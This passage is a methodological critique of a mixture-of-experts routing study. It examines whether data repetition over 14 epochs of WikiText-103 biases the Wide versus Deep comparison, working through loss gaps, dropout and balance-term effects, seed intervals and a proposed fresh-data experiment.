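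The improvement over the last 10,000 steps is weaker evidence that the last passes taught the models much. The learning rate followed a cosine curve and fell over these steps from about 19% of its peak to its final value of 10%. The three models improved by almost the same amount despite very different train–validation gaps, and a shared cause such as this decay would explain that similarity.

The closest models in Chai and Xiong's data have 45 million non-embedding parameters and 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, compared with about 52 million and 2.25 for Ternovtsii and Bilak's models. On web text, Chai and Xiong found the lowest loss at 3.8 epochs. Each of their runs had its own complete learning-rate schedule, so their result doesn't directly contradict a loss curve that is still falling at epoch 14. Training Ternovtsii and Bilak's models for four and eight epochs, each with its own learning-rate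 decay, would show whether a shorter run would have reached a lower final loss.

The falling loss also seems inconsistent with the description of the models as trained to convergence. This hardly affects the comparison between Wide and Deep, because both were improving at nearly the same rate.

In earlier experiments, rankings changed with the length of training. In six-layer models trained for 20,000 steps, or about 2.8 epochs, Deep had a perplexity of 136.7 and Wide 149.8. In the full-length runs, however, Wide was already ahead in the early epochs. It overtook a small dense baseline at about 10,000 steps, while Deep did so only at about 20,000. This does not fit well with the idea that Deep learns faster and then suffers more from repetition, as Muon did in the optimiser comparison.

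### The gap, and the word "comparable"

Ternovtsii and Bilak report a gap between training and validation loss of 0.13 nats for Wide, 0.15 for Deep and 0.02 for the dense model, which has the same total number of parameters as Wide. They call the gaps small and the first two "comparable" to the third, but Wide's gap is more than six times the dense model's, and Deep's is more than seven times. Wide's perplexity is therefore 14% higher on validation text than on training text, compared with 2% for the dense model.

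Subtracting each gap from the validation loss gives the training losses.

| Model | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 3.39 | 3.52 | 0.13 |
| Deep | 3.39 | 3.54 | 0.15 |
| Dense | 3.36 | 3.38 | 0.02 |

The dense model's loss is about 0.03 nats lower than Wide's on training text but 0.14 lower on validation text, so most of its advantage appears only on text the models had not seen. Anyone using this study to compare sparse and dense models has good reason to ask whether repetition harmed both equally.

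The true gaps may also be larger. The models trained with dropout of 0.1, and if the reported training losses come from the training log, dropout made them too high and all three gaps too small. The sparse models also had a load-balancing term in their training objective:

balance term = 0.05 × M × Σ f_i × p_i

M is the number of experts, f_i the share of tokens sent to expert i, and p_i the average probability the router gives it. If routing is perfectly even and the shares add up to one, the sum is 1/M and the term equals 0.05. Wide's true gap would be 0.18 if the logged loss included the term for a single layer, and 0.53 if it included the terms from all eight layers. The dense model has no experts to balance, so this error would make the sparse models look closer to it than they are.

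A lack of capacity does not explain the small gap, since 0.13 nats per token over 117 million tokens amounts to about 0.26 bits per parameter, well below the published capacity estimates of 0.78 and 3.6. Forgetting is also unlikely to have hidden much memorisation, because the corpus is so short that the models read almost all of it within the last 117 million tokens of training.

Even at face value, a gap of 0.13 to 0.15 is too large to rule out an effect of repetition on a comparison with a margin of 0.03. If the gap is an upper limit on the harm from repetition, that harm could still be four or five times the margin.

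### Whether memorisation cancels

The comparison between variants therefore depends on the cancellation argument, which assumes that the variants memorise equally. Ternovtsii and Bilak do not measure whether they do. The gaps for Wide and Deep differ by 0.02 nats, about as much as their validation losses differ (0.023 in the batch analysis).

The published losses don't show whether repetition harmed Deep more than Wide. The two models have the same training loss to two decimals, so the 0.02-nat difference between their gaps equals the difference between their validation losses and adds no independent information. Deep might match Wide on fresh text and lose 0.02 nats more to repetition. Or it might be 0.02 nats worse on fresh text too, lose the same amount to repetition as Wide, and have fitted its training text slightly more closely than its ability would predict.

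The claim would be overturned if either Wide or Deep led by more than 0.03 nats on fresh text. Averaged over seeds, Wide leads by 0.013 nats. For its lead on fresh text to exceed 0.03, repetition must have raised Wide's loss by at least 0.017 nats more than Deep's. For Deep to lead by more than 0.03, repetition must have raised Deep's loss by at least 0.043 nats more than Wide's. If repetition raised the loss by about 0.13 nats, a difference of 0.017 is 13% of that increase. The increases for Muon and AdamW differed by about a fifth, so a 13% difference is possible, although two optimisers have less in common than two ways of routing tokens through the same experts.

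Evidence from larger mixture-of-experts models partly supports the assumption. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and mixture-of-experts models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters (those used for a single token). They fixed the number of training tokens and varied how often the text repeated. Mixture-of-experts models did better than dense models when there was little repetition. At 80 million active parameters, however, they began to suffer clearly at 4 repeats, compared with 8 for dense models, and fell behind dense models at 32. The results were nearly the same when the training text was all Wikipedia. The damage from repetition followed the total number of parameters, whatever the number and size of the experts. Wide and Deep have almost the same total, which suggests that repetition harms them about equally.

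Jha and colleagues also propose a mechanism that could make the harms differ. In their models, the router settled early in training, and each expert then processed the same small part of the corpus in every pass. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that by the end of training, Deep chose almost the same four experts in all three rounds, with 97% overlap. A token in Deep therefore reaches about four different experts, compared with twelve in Wide. If routing is even, each of Deep's experts sees about 0.46 million token positions per pass over the corpus, and each of Wide's sees about 1.4 million.

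Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, examined models from the same runs and found only 3 of 8,192 experts unused, so routing spreads over nearly the whole pool. Deep's experts might therefore fit their smaller shares of text more closely, which would be consistent with Deep's larger gap. Nobody has tested this, and the effect is probably limited because the experts hold only about a fifth of each model's parameters.

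### OpenWebText

On OpenWebText, with three seeds per variant, Wide reached a perplexity of 34.25 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and Deep 34.22 with 0.02. Ternovtsii and Bilak point out that the difference of 0.03 is about six times smaller than the variation between seeds. That comparison says little about precision, because a noisy experiment can produce a small difference by luck. With three runs per design, the standard error is

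√(0.20² + 0.02²)/√3 ≈ 0.12

Nearly all the variation comes from Wide, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 4.3, and the interval extends about 0.5 perplexity (roughly 0.015 nats) on either side of the 0.03 perplexity difference. The interval is compatible with a modest lead for either design, but it lies well inside the margin of 0.03 nats, so the result supports equivalence on this corpus.

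The amount of training is unclear. Ternovtsii and Bilak report 507 million unique tokens and about 6.5 epochs, which makes 3.3 billion training tokens, twice the budget of the main runs. With the main budget, the models would have made only 3.2 passes over the data, so either these runs were twice as long as the main ones or the reported epoch count is double the true number.

On either reading, this tests the effect of repetition as well as of a new corpus. By Chai and Xiong's formula, repetition raises the loss by about 0.019 bits per byte for 6.5 epochs and about 0.007 for 3.2. For the WikiText-103 runs, the formula gives more than ten times the larger figure, as the next calculation shows. Wide's average lead over Deep fell from 0.013 nats on WikiText-103 to about zero on OpenWebText, as expected if repetition had harmed Deep more on WikiText-103. But the rough 95% interval for the change,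 −0.002 to 0.029 nats, includes zero, so chance could also explain it.

### An extrapolation from the cost formula

The following estimate is an extrapolation, because it applies a formula fitted to dense models, with no dropout or weight decay, to sparse models that had both. Wide has 84.7 million parameters, so

z = 13 × 84.7/117 ≈ 9.4

cost ≈ 0.0203 × 9.4^1.07 ≈ 0.22 bits per byte

At 4 to 5 bytes per token, that is 0.6 to 0.8 nats per token, about five times Wide's gap and at least twenty times the equivalence margin.

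Applying the formula here takes little extrapolation, because Chai and Xiong's runs include larger values of z and one of their AdamW models is close to this case. That model had about 86 million parameters in total and made 16 passes over 200 million tokens. Its measured loss penalty was 0.131 bits per byte, and the formula gives 0.150. A penalty of several tenths of a nat would be unsurprising for a dense model trained this way without dropout.

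This is hard to believe for Ternovtsii and Bilak's models, because subtracting 0.6 to 0.8 nats from Wide's loss implies a perplexity of about 16 to 18 after training on 1.64 billion tokens of fresh Wikipedia text. The same calculation for OpenWebText, with 3.3 billion training tokens, gives about 32. Perplexities on different corpora are only loosely comparable, but Wikipedia would have to be remarkably easy to predict for a perplexity of 16 to 18 to be plausible.

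The gap supports the same conclusion. A gap of 0.13 and a 0.6 increase in loss from repetition could both be correct only if the condition that makes the gap an upper limit on that increase failed badly. A model trained on fresh text would need a loss of 2.9 or less on unseen articles, while Wide had a loss of 3.39 on articles it had been trained on fourteen times. In Chai and Xiong's runs with ordinary epochs, the estimated increase was smaller than the gap.

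Dropout is the most likely reason for the discrepancy. Jha and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the damage from heavy repetition in both dense and mixture-of-experts models, though no method they tried fully matched training on unique text. Weight decay is an unlikely reason, because values between 0.05 and 0.4 made no clear difference in Jha and colleagues' experiments, and Ternovtsii and Bilak used only 0.01.

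Sparsity is also unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Wu and colleagues measured a benefit in a different kind of sparse network, and the mixture-of-experts models of Jha and colleagues overfitted more than dense ones. An understated gap between training and held-out loss could explain part of the discrepancy, especially if the training loss included the load-balancing term.

The true increase in loss is probably well below 0.6 nats, but it can't be determined from the published figures. Even an increase of 0.1 nats would be three times the margin, so the comparison would still depend on the increase being nearly the same for each variant.

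### The run that would settle it

At about 80 million parameters, and on the repeated corpora tested, these ways of routing tokens lead to losses within 0.03 nats of each other. The same plausibly holds on fresh text, because the variants share their experts, recipe and total size, and Wide and Deep were also close on OpenWebText. But the claim as worded is about routing in general, and it remains an assumption that all ways of routing affect loss equally.

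A later paper by the same researchers, *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), gives a reason to check. It compared a standard dense model with a design that routes tokens among several narrow blocks, each with its own attention. After about eight epochs of WikiText-103, the new design was worse, with a perplexity of 30.95 against 30.26. After one pass over 15 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks, it was better, with 6.49 against 6.65. It went from 0.022 nats behind to 0.024 nats ahead, a change larger than the margin used for routing.

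Something other than repetition may have caused the reversal, because the corpus, the tokenizer, the length of the text passages and the amount of training also changed. On the textbooks, the new design overtook the dense one only after about 5 billion fresh tokens, but the whole WikiText-103 run processed about 0.8 billion. The reversal may have occurred simply because the new design needs longer training.

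For Wide and Deep, the decisive experiment is one pass over 1.64 billion fresh tokens with the same batch size, schedule and dropout. WikiText-103 is too small for this, but FineWeb-Edu is large enough, and Ternovtsii and Bilak have already used 20 billion tokens of it for single-epoch runs. To measure how much repetition harms each design, they could also train both for 14 passes over a 117-million-token subset of the same text and score all the models on one validation set.

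A Wide run took 7.4 hours on a single consumer graphics card, and a Deep run took 8.9. Running six seeds of both designs on both kinds of text would therefore take about 200 hours, less than half the 460 hours the original study used. If the paired differences vary as much as they did on WikiText-103, six pairs would give a 90% interval of about ±0.005 nats for the difference between the designs on fresh text, and about ±0.007 nats for the difference in how much repetition raises each design's loss. The fresh-text interval alone would be enough to decide whether the routing claim holds without repetition.

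The existing models could first be scored on a sample of their training text, with dropout off and the balance term left out. This would take only minutes and would show whether the gaps really are 0.13, 0.15 and 0.02.
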